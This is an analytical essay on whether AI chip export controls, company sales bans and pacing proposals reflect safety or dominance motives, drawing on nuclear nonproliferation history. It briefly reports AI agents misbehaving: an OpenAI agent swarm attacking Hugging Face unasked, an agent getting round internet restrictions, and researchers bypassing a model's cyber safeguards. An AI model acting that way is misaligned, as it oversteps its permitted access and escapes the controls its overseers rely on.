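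The Trump administration soon took their side. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework. It told its officials not to enforce the framework and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. The department said the framework would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status.

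None of these reasons concerned whether Poland or India was likely to leak chips. The department addressed that risk separately, in guidance it issued with the announcement. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the change as a move from broad licensing to more tailored controls. According to Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, which points to new limits on chip sales to China, the US still aimed to keep American AI technology from adversaries.

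So an administration that openly wanted American dominance in AI thought the caps would hinder it. Someone who wants dominance could cap a middle-group country's chip purchases to stop it competing, or encourage those purchases so that it doesn't buy from Huawei. Both the caps and their removal are therefore only weak evidence of a dominance motive.

### A company that bans by ownership

In September 2025, Anthropic became the first American AI company to refuse customers with direct or indirect Chinese majority owners, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Until then, a Chinese company could get around the regional ban by setting up a subsidiary in a place like Singapore.

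Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives several reasons for the restrictions. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argued that their foreign subsidiaries can't easily refuse. It feared its models would end up helping hostile armies and spies. It also mentioned distillation, and said the barred companies could use its models "to compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Anthropic is one of those trusted companies, so it stated a commercial interest alongside the security argument.

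Restricting access by ownership addresses the worry about legal pressure fairly well, because a parent company in Beijing can give orders to a subsidiary in Singapore. It is poorly suited to preventing accidents and ordinary crime, because a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner would lose access even if its security was excellent, while a careless company with American owners would keep it. Although Anthropic described the ban in terms of authoritarianism, the ban more closely tracks whether Washington regards a government as an adversary. Anthropic's list of supported countries includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy.

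The breadth of the ban is some evidence against a purely commercial motive. If Anthropic had only wanted to stop competitors from copying its models, it could have barred AI developers and kept selling to Chinese-owned shops and carmakers. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the change could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions. But investors had just valued Anthropic at $183 billion, so it could afford such a loss to gain an advantage elsewhere.

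One such advantage was a good reputation in Washington. Three months later Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, cited the ban to a Senate subcommittee as an example of a company putting American security first. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) also recommended tighter chip controls, which would benefit Anthropic commercially as well. He wanted the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible" and introduced his proposals as ways to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI".

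Taken literally, a lead as large as possible has no limit, so it can't be just what safety requires. Anthropic's later figure of 12 to 24 months is easier to reconcile with a safety motive. Witnesses adopt the vocabulary of the senators they want to persuade, and Chhabra also argued that the leading country would decide whether AI spread democratic or authoritarian values. His words are still better evidence of a dominance motive than the ban is, because a company that feared only Chinese military use would have imposed much the same ban.

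### Who may have the bomb

Researchers who study nuclear weapons have had more cases to compare than those who study AI restrictions. In *Force or Friendship?* (2014), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig used great powers' policies from 1945 to 2000 to test two explanations for why they opposed some countries' nuclear programmes more than others. The first was that great powers oppose their enemies' programmes and tolerate their friends'. The second was that they oppose programmes in countries where they can project power (send forces and fight), because a country with the bomb is much harder to attack or threaten.

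Kroenig found some support for both, but the ability to project power explained the policies considerably better. That looks like a dominance motive, since the great power stands to lose its freedom to coerce others. But fear of harm could produce part of the same pattern. A country that can send forces to a region often already has soldiers and allies there, and they would be in danger if a war there became nuclear.

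The historian Francis Gavin treats stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as a central aim of American strategy since 1945. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he describes how the United States used treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and threats of force to restrain friends and enemies alike. In the 1970s, for example, it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both of which it was protecting, to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. Gavin thinks Washington wanted both to avoid nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action, so on his account its motives were mixed.

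Washington's pressure on friendly states counts against the idea that it feared only hostile ones. It doesn't show that Washington wanted dominance, because someone who thought every additional nuclear power made war or an accident more likely would also have pressured friendly states.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nonproliferation while remaining rivals, because both gained by keeping the bomb from other countries. The AI equivalent would be an agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep everyone else from building frontier AI. Neither country's main competitor would then be a target, so anyone who looked for a dominance motive only in how the two treat each other would miss it.

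The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which countries began to sign in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire one. This allowed Communist China to have the bomb, although Washington had considered attacking its programme a few years earlier, but not West Germany or Japan, both American allies. The division depended on who already had the bomb rather than on friendship or good practice, which is how a group of incumbents would choose.

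Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and didn't want any, began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 for a treaty to stop their spread. Countries without the bomb had their own reason to accept a treaty that let only the existing nuclear powers keep it, because the treaty also kept the bomb from their neighbours. So a restriction that favours incumbents can still have sincere support from those it disadvantages.

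The Baruch Plan, an earlier American proposal from 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under the control of an international body. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think the later treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both benefited from limiting the bomb's spread. They doubt that countries will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what would make it stable.

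### What the method would need for AI

Kroenig could separate the effect of friendship from the effect of being able to project power because the historical record includes friends within reach and enemies out of reach. The record on AI covers only two leading countries and a few years of restrictions. The most useful additional case would be a friendly country with laboratories as good as America's. If Washington kept selling chips to French companies after they had caught up, for example, that would be good evidence that it did not want to dominate everyone.

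It is also easier to see when a country gets the bomb than when it catches up in AI, because it usually tests one. Hatz lists differences that critics of the nuclear comparison have raised, including that AI is digital and hard to detect, has uses across the economy, and comes largely from private companies. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as catching up. They would also need measures of hostility and security that didn't depend on the restrictions they wanted to explain.

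Licence applications might be better to study than countries, because there are many more of them. Researchers could compare friendly buyers that train frontier models with friendly banks that have equally good security. If the bureau refused the developers more often, that could suggest a dominance motive, but the bureau might also think that a theft from them would do more harm.

A better comparison would be between two developers in friendly countries with equally capable models and equally good security, only one of which competes commercially with American companies. A stolen copy of either model would be equally dangerous, so fear of theft wouldn't justify treating the developers differently. If the bureau regularly refused the competitor and supplied the other, dominance would be the likelier motive. The Commerce Department generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders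 can't currently make this comparison.

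## Does the restriction bind those who impose it?

Outsiders can't read the Commerce Department's licence files, but they can see what the American government lets American companies do. Fear of losing control of AI is a reason to restrict domestic laboratories at least as tightly as foreign ones, so it can't explain a policy of keeping chips from foreigners while urging domestic laboratories to go faster. A wish to stay ahead would explain both parts of that policy.

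Fear of a hostile army would also explain both. The test is therefore useful against officials who defend one-sided restrictions by citing runaway AI, but much less useful against those who cite the Chinese army.

A country can also bind itself while giving up little. Suppose the country with the largest fishing fleet wants to save the cod. If it bans only foreign boats, its neighbours will conclude that it wants the fish for itself. If it gets every country to cut its catch by a fifth, it binds itself too, but it keeps its share of the fish and may sell them at a higher price. Equal quotas would end its lead. An official who cared only about cod could accept either the cut or the quotas, while one who cared only about the fleet would accept the cut and fight the quotas. To judge the restrictor's motives, we therefore need to know how much it gives up under a rule as well as whether the rule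 applies to it.

### Amodei's two requests

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) is a good case to study because he asks for limits on both his own company and China. He gives two reasons for slowing down, both about losing control. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because this is increasingly happening, and he fears it could outrun people's ability to understand what they have built. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

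Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and to spend it making them safer. He isn't asking anyone to stop training models.

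These steps would bind Anthropic, as one would expect if the motive were fear of losing control. But Amodei adds that coordinated pacing would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In that respect his plan resembles the equal cut in the catch, which keeps the largest fleet in first place.

His requests about China go further. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants no sales of advanced chips, a crackdown on smuggling, and measures against "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries". He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) quotes his forecast that the measures would slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next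 3-5 years".

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, explains how Amodei connects the two requests. On Amodei's account, companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects could pull ahead. Those projects would run the risks American companies were trying to avoid. If nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

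That rule explains why he would want a longer lead. China is about six or seven months behind by recent estimates, so a slowdown of a year or two would use up more than the current lead. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic had hoped for would roughly cover the slowdown.

But Amodei, like Anthropic's paper, expects the American lead to grow. If the two countries now advance equally fast and American companies cut their speed by a third, the controls would have to cut China's speed by more than a third to widen the gap. He may have meant the effect of the controls before anyone slowed down. If he meant the combined effect of the controls and the slowdown, he was planning to end up further ahead than he started, and he needs a reason for that besides buying time.

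### Critics in Beijing and Washington

China Daily called the proposal self-serving, and other Chinese critics also focused on what Amodei wanted done to China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that only appeared to be about global security. According to Sputnik, Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who used to work with Amodei, complained that Amodei had combined AI safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests in a single framework.

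Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator also quoted by Sputnik, called the argument contradictory because Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. The two aims aren't strictly contradictory, since the superpowers cooperated on nonproliferation while they were rivals. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raises a harder version of the problem in WYSO's report, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington kept restricting China's computing power. Beijing would be agreeing to go slowly while Washington also held it back.

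*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the best-argued American criticism. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. Karpf writes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and that every part of the plan would benefit the company. He also doubts that the evaluators would be much of a check. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas a company could pay its evaluators so little that they would soon apply to work for it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor before the company collapsed in fraud.

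Karpf also remarks that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay going public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share offering. Postponing it would have been an expensive sign of sincerity, so not doing so is some evidence for Karpf's view, though not strong evidence. OpenAI was preparing an offering too, and a company that gave up the money while its rivals didn't would have had less to spend on safety as well as on chips. Karpf's point about who was winning matters more, because a leader who asks everyone to slow down together is also asking the others to stay behind.

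Other critics thought the plan would help the wrong country. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump, who had rejected a slowdown within hours of the essay. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Business Day's *Trump dismisses 'very negative forces' warning over AI risks* (2026) reports that he said people were "bringing up things that won't happen". Two days later he called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that his allies dismissed the companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. Washington and Chinese state media were therefore making much the same accusation against the same man.

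Trump's policy was close to denying AI to rivals while accelerating it at home. He kept the controls on the most advanced chips, and his administration had titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, his former AI adviser David Sacks had put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Fear of losing control of AI can't explain this combination. But Trump doesn't claim to have that fear, so he isn't using it as a pretext. "Whoever wins AI wins" could express either a wish for dominance or a fear of what China would do if it won.

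He also withheld less from China than someone set on dominance might have. NDTV reports that he was open to selling it Nvidia's H200 chips and had held off on sanctions over distillation. One reason for caution was that Beijing could restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American weapons makers need. By the end of September, the White House had also reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

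### If the leader slows alone

People usually defend acceleration at home by arguing that a country that slows down alone will fall behind. Amodei agreed in an early 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, that China would "jump ahead" in that case.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this defence depends on the odds. Suppose two countries are competing to build a very powerful AI, and whichever succeeds first determines the outcome. If the leader races, it is sure to win, with a 20% chance of disaster. If it takes care, the chance of disaster if it wins falls to 5%, but the rival has a probability q of overtaking it. If the rival wins, the chance of disaster is 35%, counting both accidents and what the rival might do with its power.

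Taking care is then the safer choice when 5(1 − q) + 35q is less than 20, which means q < 1/2. An official who thought a rival's win had an 80% chance of ending in disaster would find taking care safer only if q were below 1/5. Someone who cared only about winning would race whenever q was above zero. So a leader's refusal to slow down is good evidence of a dominance motive only if the rival has little chance of overtaking it.

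Chip controls and a slowdown can also complement each other in this race. If the controls cut q from 30% to 10%, the more fearful official gains a safety reason to slow down. That answers Xiang's complaint, at least in principle. Someone who obtains the controls and then refuses to slow down also has less of an excuse than before.

The numbers don't account for some important possibilities. If the rival lost control of its AI, the damage could reach everyone, even if the leader had won the race. The rival might also slow down when it saw the leader do so.

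Whether China would overtake the United States is partly an empirical question. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China, now six or seven months behind, would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. It compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to avoid the wind. They distil American models, copy proven American methods, and pick up ideas from published research. Suppose following saves China about six months. If American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change.

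Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead more. ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the lead but not eliminate it, partly because China is so short of chips. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at about 16 times China's. If these estimates are roughly right, q is fairly small for a modest slowdown, and "every month counts" is a poor reason to refuse one.

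I would put less weight on the argument about release delays than on the one about chips.

A spy inside an American company can copy a model before the company releases it, and a long delay before release would give the spy's employers a chance to use it first. The estimate also supports Amodei's request for curbs on distillation because, by its figures, China would be about twice as far behind without distillation.

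In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if Beijing seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. Beijing would find it hard to call such a pause self-serving, since the pause would give Chinese companies a chance to catch up.

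Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks companies can build AI safely and authoritarian states must not build it first. He and Lifland can both have a safety motive and still disagree about a pause, because they have different views of how long the safety work will take.

### Delays that cost something

AI companies have also held back some of their own work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. These pauses delayed the companies' work, but they followed incidents in which the companies' own agents had misbehaved, so the companies may have been worried about people's safety, about lawsuits, or about both.

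Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain that way. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

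Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair, and the delay is better evidence against a purely commercial motive than anything in his essays. It is weaker evidence about whether he wants American dominance, since Google carried on and the American lead over China barely shrank.

Outsiders also have to take his word that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. Embedded evaluators could check this, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld some of the access they promised evaluators, to protect trade secrets.

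Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which a newly trained model that advances the frontier can't help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. We would expect this difference if Anthropic fears being second, because a company can accept a longer wait if its competitors have to wait too.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made the usual criticism of such rules, that they let incumbents with many lawyers shut out newcomers. But if Congress copied Anthropic's condition about advancing the frontier, this rule might instead delay whichever company was ahead and spare those catching up. An American law wouldn't slow Chinese companies, though, and thezvi notes that Amodei's second essay also backs three bills to restrain China.

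### China's limits on itself

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Companies that offer it to the public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. China's own companies must spend money and time complying with these rules. But the rules exempt research on systems that aren't offered to the public, and a company would probably first lose control of a new system in a research laboratory.

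Officials who restrict their own companies must be worried about something, but not necessarily the danger under discussion. WYSO reports that Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". He also worried that American models could find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure. The safety framework that a Chinese standards body published that month is closer to Amodei's concerns because it covers AI that improves itself beyond human control. But a standards body can recommend precautions without having the power to stop a training run.

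Beijing's support for open models is hard to reconcile with a fear of criminals. Chen warned about AI in the hands of "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives", who can also use open models. Openness suits a country that is behind, because it wins foreign users for Chinese companies and makes it harder for American ones to charge high prices. It also costs Chinese companies revenue, and 80,000 Hours reports that the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

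People who build these models may have other reasons. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu wants everyone to have frontier AI "in an open and cheap way" and doesn't trust Anthropic to provide it. He expects AI to take over much of his work, but he keeps building it because he thinks other companies would develop their models even if he slacked off. Amodei's reason for not pausing is similar.

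China has also proposed a world AI organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. If the organisation could inspect Chinese laboratories or limit their training, China's support for it would be good evidence of a safety motive. If it mainly set standards and shared technology with poorer countries, it would constrain Beijing little while giving it influence.

Trump was willing to sell the H200 chip to China, but NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided it in order to develop China's own chip industry. Chinese laboratories may therefore go without the chip because of their own government, much as they would under an American ban. Beijing is making a real sacrifice, but for independence from American suppliers, which has little to do with AI safety. States make sacrifices for power as well as for safety, so a sacrifice is evidence of a safety motive only if it would reduce the danger in question.

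### Motives for opposing a restriction

Beijing's opposition to American restrictions is no easier to interpret. A Chinese official who wanted everyone to share the benefits of AI would oppose the chip controls, and so would one who wanted China to dominate AI and needed the chips to do it. When American agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation, the commerce ministry replied that many companies used the technique and that Washington wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry". A July headline in China Daily, *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), had attributed a call to protect closed models to commercial fear. Chinese companies that learn from those models have a commercial reason to object to protecting them.

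China's own export policy is more informative than its complaints. China is the dominant supplier of rare earths and has restricted their export. NDTV describes a truce in which China guaranteed supplies in return for lower American tariffs. Chinese officials evidently don't always object when a government uses its control of a scarce input against a rival, though they can call their own restrictions retaliation.

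American positions can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic has spent millions of dollars lobbying for safety rules but would strongly oppose any policy it thought gave China a chance to pull ahead, according to 观察者网's *"不能让中国追上"，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of Guardian reporting. That position is equally consistent with fear of Chinese power and fear of Chinese competition.

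An offer that would bind both sides could separate some of these motives. Suppose Washington offered to sell China more chips if both countries opened their frontier laboratories to the same inspectors. A Chinese government that wanted only to catch up would try to get the chips without the inspectors, while one that feared losing control of AI would have a reason to want both. Making the offer would also reveal something about Washington's motives, since inspections would slow American companies too. In September 2026 the two governments took a much smaller step, towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't require either of them to slow down.

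## What does a restriction's change over time reveal?

Washington hasn't offered China chips in return for inspections, but it has changed its own restrictions many times since 2022, each time under somewhat different conditions. An event that changes the danger from AI but not the rival's competitive position may show why an official wants a restriction, much like the rain in Koopmans' crop market.

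Someone who wants a restriction for safety is likely to tighten it when she learns of a new danger, and loosen it when someone has dealt with the danger or the restriction no longer prevents it. If she wants dominance, she is likely to tighten it when a rival catches up, and keep it after the danger has gone.

### Who would keep the ban?

The official in the invented example gave safety a weight w and her country's lead the remaining weight, and the chip ban scored 6 on both. Suppose lost sales also subtract 2 from the ban's total score, whatever her weights are. She keeps the ban as long as that total is above zero.

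| What has changed | Safety | Lead | Cost | Who keeps the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 2 | Everyone |
| The danger has gone | 0 | 6 | 2 | Officials with w below 2/3 |
| The rival is still dangerous but no longer competes | 6 | 0 | 2 | Officials with w above 1/3 |
| The ban no longer keeps chips from anyone | 0 | 0 | 2 | Nobody |
| The rival retaliates | 6 | 6 | 7 | Nobody |

Once the danger has gone, the total is 6(1 − w) − 2, which is above zero only if w is below 2/3. An observer who began by treating every weight as equally likely would lower their average estimate of w from 1/2 to 1/3 if the official kept the ban, and raise it to 5/6 if she dropped it. The observer learns more when she drops it, because fewer officials would do so. But if the ban stops working altogether, or the harm from retaliation outweighs any benefit from the ban, every official drops it and the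 observer learns nothing about w.

Officials also keep rules because abolishing them takes work. If the work lowers an official's payoff by 1, only an official with w above 5/6 would abolish the ban after the danger had gone. If it lowers the payoff by 2, even an official who cares only about safety has no reason to abolish it. An old restriction that nobody has repealed is therefore weak evidence of a dominance motive. A decision to renew or widen it would be better evidence.

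A ban can also fail at one purpose before the other. An army may need only a few thousand chips to run targeting software, which smugglers can supply, while a company needs hundreds of thousands to train frontier models. A leaky ban might then do little against the army but still hold back the company, and its scores would be the same as if the danger had gone.

### Chip controls after October 2022

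American officials changed the aim of their chip policy shortly before they changed the rules. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo treats several speeches on technology as the start of a new doctrine, including one that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave on September 16, 2022. Until then the United States had used a sliding scale, trying to stay some distance ahead of China, which let it sell older technology as its own improved. Sullivan now wanted as large a lead as possible. He also promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies.

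The new aim looks like a dominance motive because it sets no limit on the lead. Sullivan announced it two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so public alarm about chatbots can't have prompted it. But fear of the Chinese army could have, if he thought any extra computing power would make that army more dangerous. Triolo also cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security, who says the export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance.

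The October 2022 rule came three weeks after the speech. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* lists further rules from October 2023, October 2024, December 2024 and January 2025 (the AI Diffusion Framework). According to Triolo, the government has also added more than a thousand Chinese firms to the Entity List since 2022. He advises companies on China and thinks the controls have become far too broad, but the dates and numbers don't depend on his opinion.

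Triolo complains that officials never updated their definition of an advanced chip. The October 2022 rule set the threshold for logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres, although the leading factories were already making them at 7 and 5. A fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary goods as the industry advances. Both someone who wanted the largest possible lead and someone who feared a particular weapon would leave the threshold unchanged, the latter because a chip that could guide a missile in 2022 can still guide one today.

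Several expansions of the chip restrictions followed a new Nvidia product. In October 2023 officials restricted the chips that Nvidia had modified to fit the 2022 limits. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits. The H20 turned out to be very good at inference (running a trained model), which was becoming more important. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia, AMD and Intel by letter that chips it had previously approved now needed licences, which it would normally refuse.

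Anyone who wanted the original rule to work would have closed these gaps, whatever their motive. The more revealing decisions came later in 2025, when the same administration began to loosen the controls.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In July 2025, three months after the letters, the administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. The H20 had not changed, and the administration had not announced any new finding that the Chinese army was less dangerous or less interested in the chip.

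On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, and AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. The bureau would decide case by case on chips that scored below 21,000, instead of presuming refusal. That limit was more than four times the threshold it had set in October 2022.

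Some of the conditions concern security. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must name any remote users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm they are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

Others protect the American lead. An exporter can't send China more than half as many of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and exports must not delay any American customer's order. If American companies buy two million H200s, Chinese companies may buy up to a million, and that limit doubles if American purchases double. In effect, the bureau had gone back to a sliding scale. A limit based on what an army needed for a particular weapon wouldn't rise with American purchases. The bureau wrote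 that it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and cited a need to maintain American "technological superiority".

That is good evidence that the bureau cared about the lead, but not of why it cared. An official who feared China's army could also want a limit relative to American strength, because armies fight other armies. An official who feared accidents or criminals would have no use for such a limit.

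The bureau did not loosen the rule for Chinese companies abroad. It may now approve a Chinese company's application for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but it will normally refuse the same company if the data centre is in Malaysia, even though the Chinese army could more easily take over the one in Shanghai. The difference would make sense if the bureau wanted to keep Chinese cloud companies from competing with American ones in other countries, but it may just have left an older rule alone while it carried out the president's announcement.

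### Selling for a fee

Neither motive explains the fee very well. If a chip helps the Chinese army or helps Chinese companies catch up, it does so whether or not Washington gets a quarter of the price. Someone who thought exports would increase American dominance by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips would want the chips to be cheap. A fee makes them more expensive and gives buyers another reason to switch to Huawei.

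Officials gave economic reasons for the sales. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump as saying they would support jobs, strengthen manufacturing and "benefit American taxpayers". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This fits a dominance motive, but it is a reason to sell the chips, not to charge a fee.

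Revenue is the simplest explanation of the fee, and JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a "direct financial benefit" to the government as part of the strategy. The rule's details support this explanation. Only chips exported from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, and the bureau still presumes refusal for chips shipped to China directly from a factory in another country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge a tariff when a chip enters the country for testing. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. The tariff has exemptions that support American data centres and start-ups, so the obvious chips left to tax are those only passing through the country. Routing chips through the United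 States does allow an American laboratory to test them, but a trustworthy laboratory in Taiwan could do that too.

Suppose the official puts a third weight, v, on government revenue and divides the remaining 1 − v between safety and the lead. Ignoring lost sales, the ban still scores 6 on both safety and the lead, so its total is 6(1 − v) however she divides the rest. If selling for a fee scores 8 on revenue and nothing on the other two, she sells when 8v is greater than 6(1 − v), which means v > 3/7. Selling therefore shows that she cares a lot about revenue, but not whether she would otherwise have kept the ban for safety or for dominance.

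She may also have stopped believing that the ban works. If she now thinks it scores 0 on both, she sells at any v above zero. Triolo argues roughly that it doesn't work, pointing out that Chinese laboratories keep releasing better models and that Chinese chipmakers have improved faster because of the controls. But if the projections that Anthropic cites are right, and Huawei's chips will together provide only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, the ban still denies China computing power that it can't replace.

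Washington has also earned less from the H200 than it might have hoped. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks was already saying in January that China was rejecting the chip. According to Triolo, the conditions had kept the US government from approving any H200 exports by late February.

### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, which makes it easier to compare the order with the danger that prompted it.

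Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted partners in the company's Project Glasswing, who could use it for defence. According to a source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and the government had not objected.

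On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat", and gave no further details.

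Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national from both models, and Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the order meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

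On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Anthropic's technical staff had been talking to officials almost every day since Friday, and on Monday they met at the Commerce Department to negotiate a solution. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. A US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency rejected the first fixes. Anthropic says the Center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts may be true, since strong safeguards can still fail in some cases.

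On June 26 Lutnick let certain organizations use Mythos. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that there were more than 100, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. Fable remained offline. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was back online worldwide the next day. Anthropic said the new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests.

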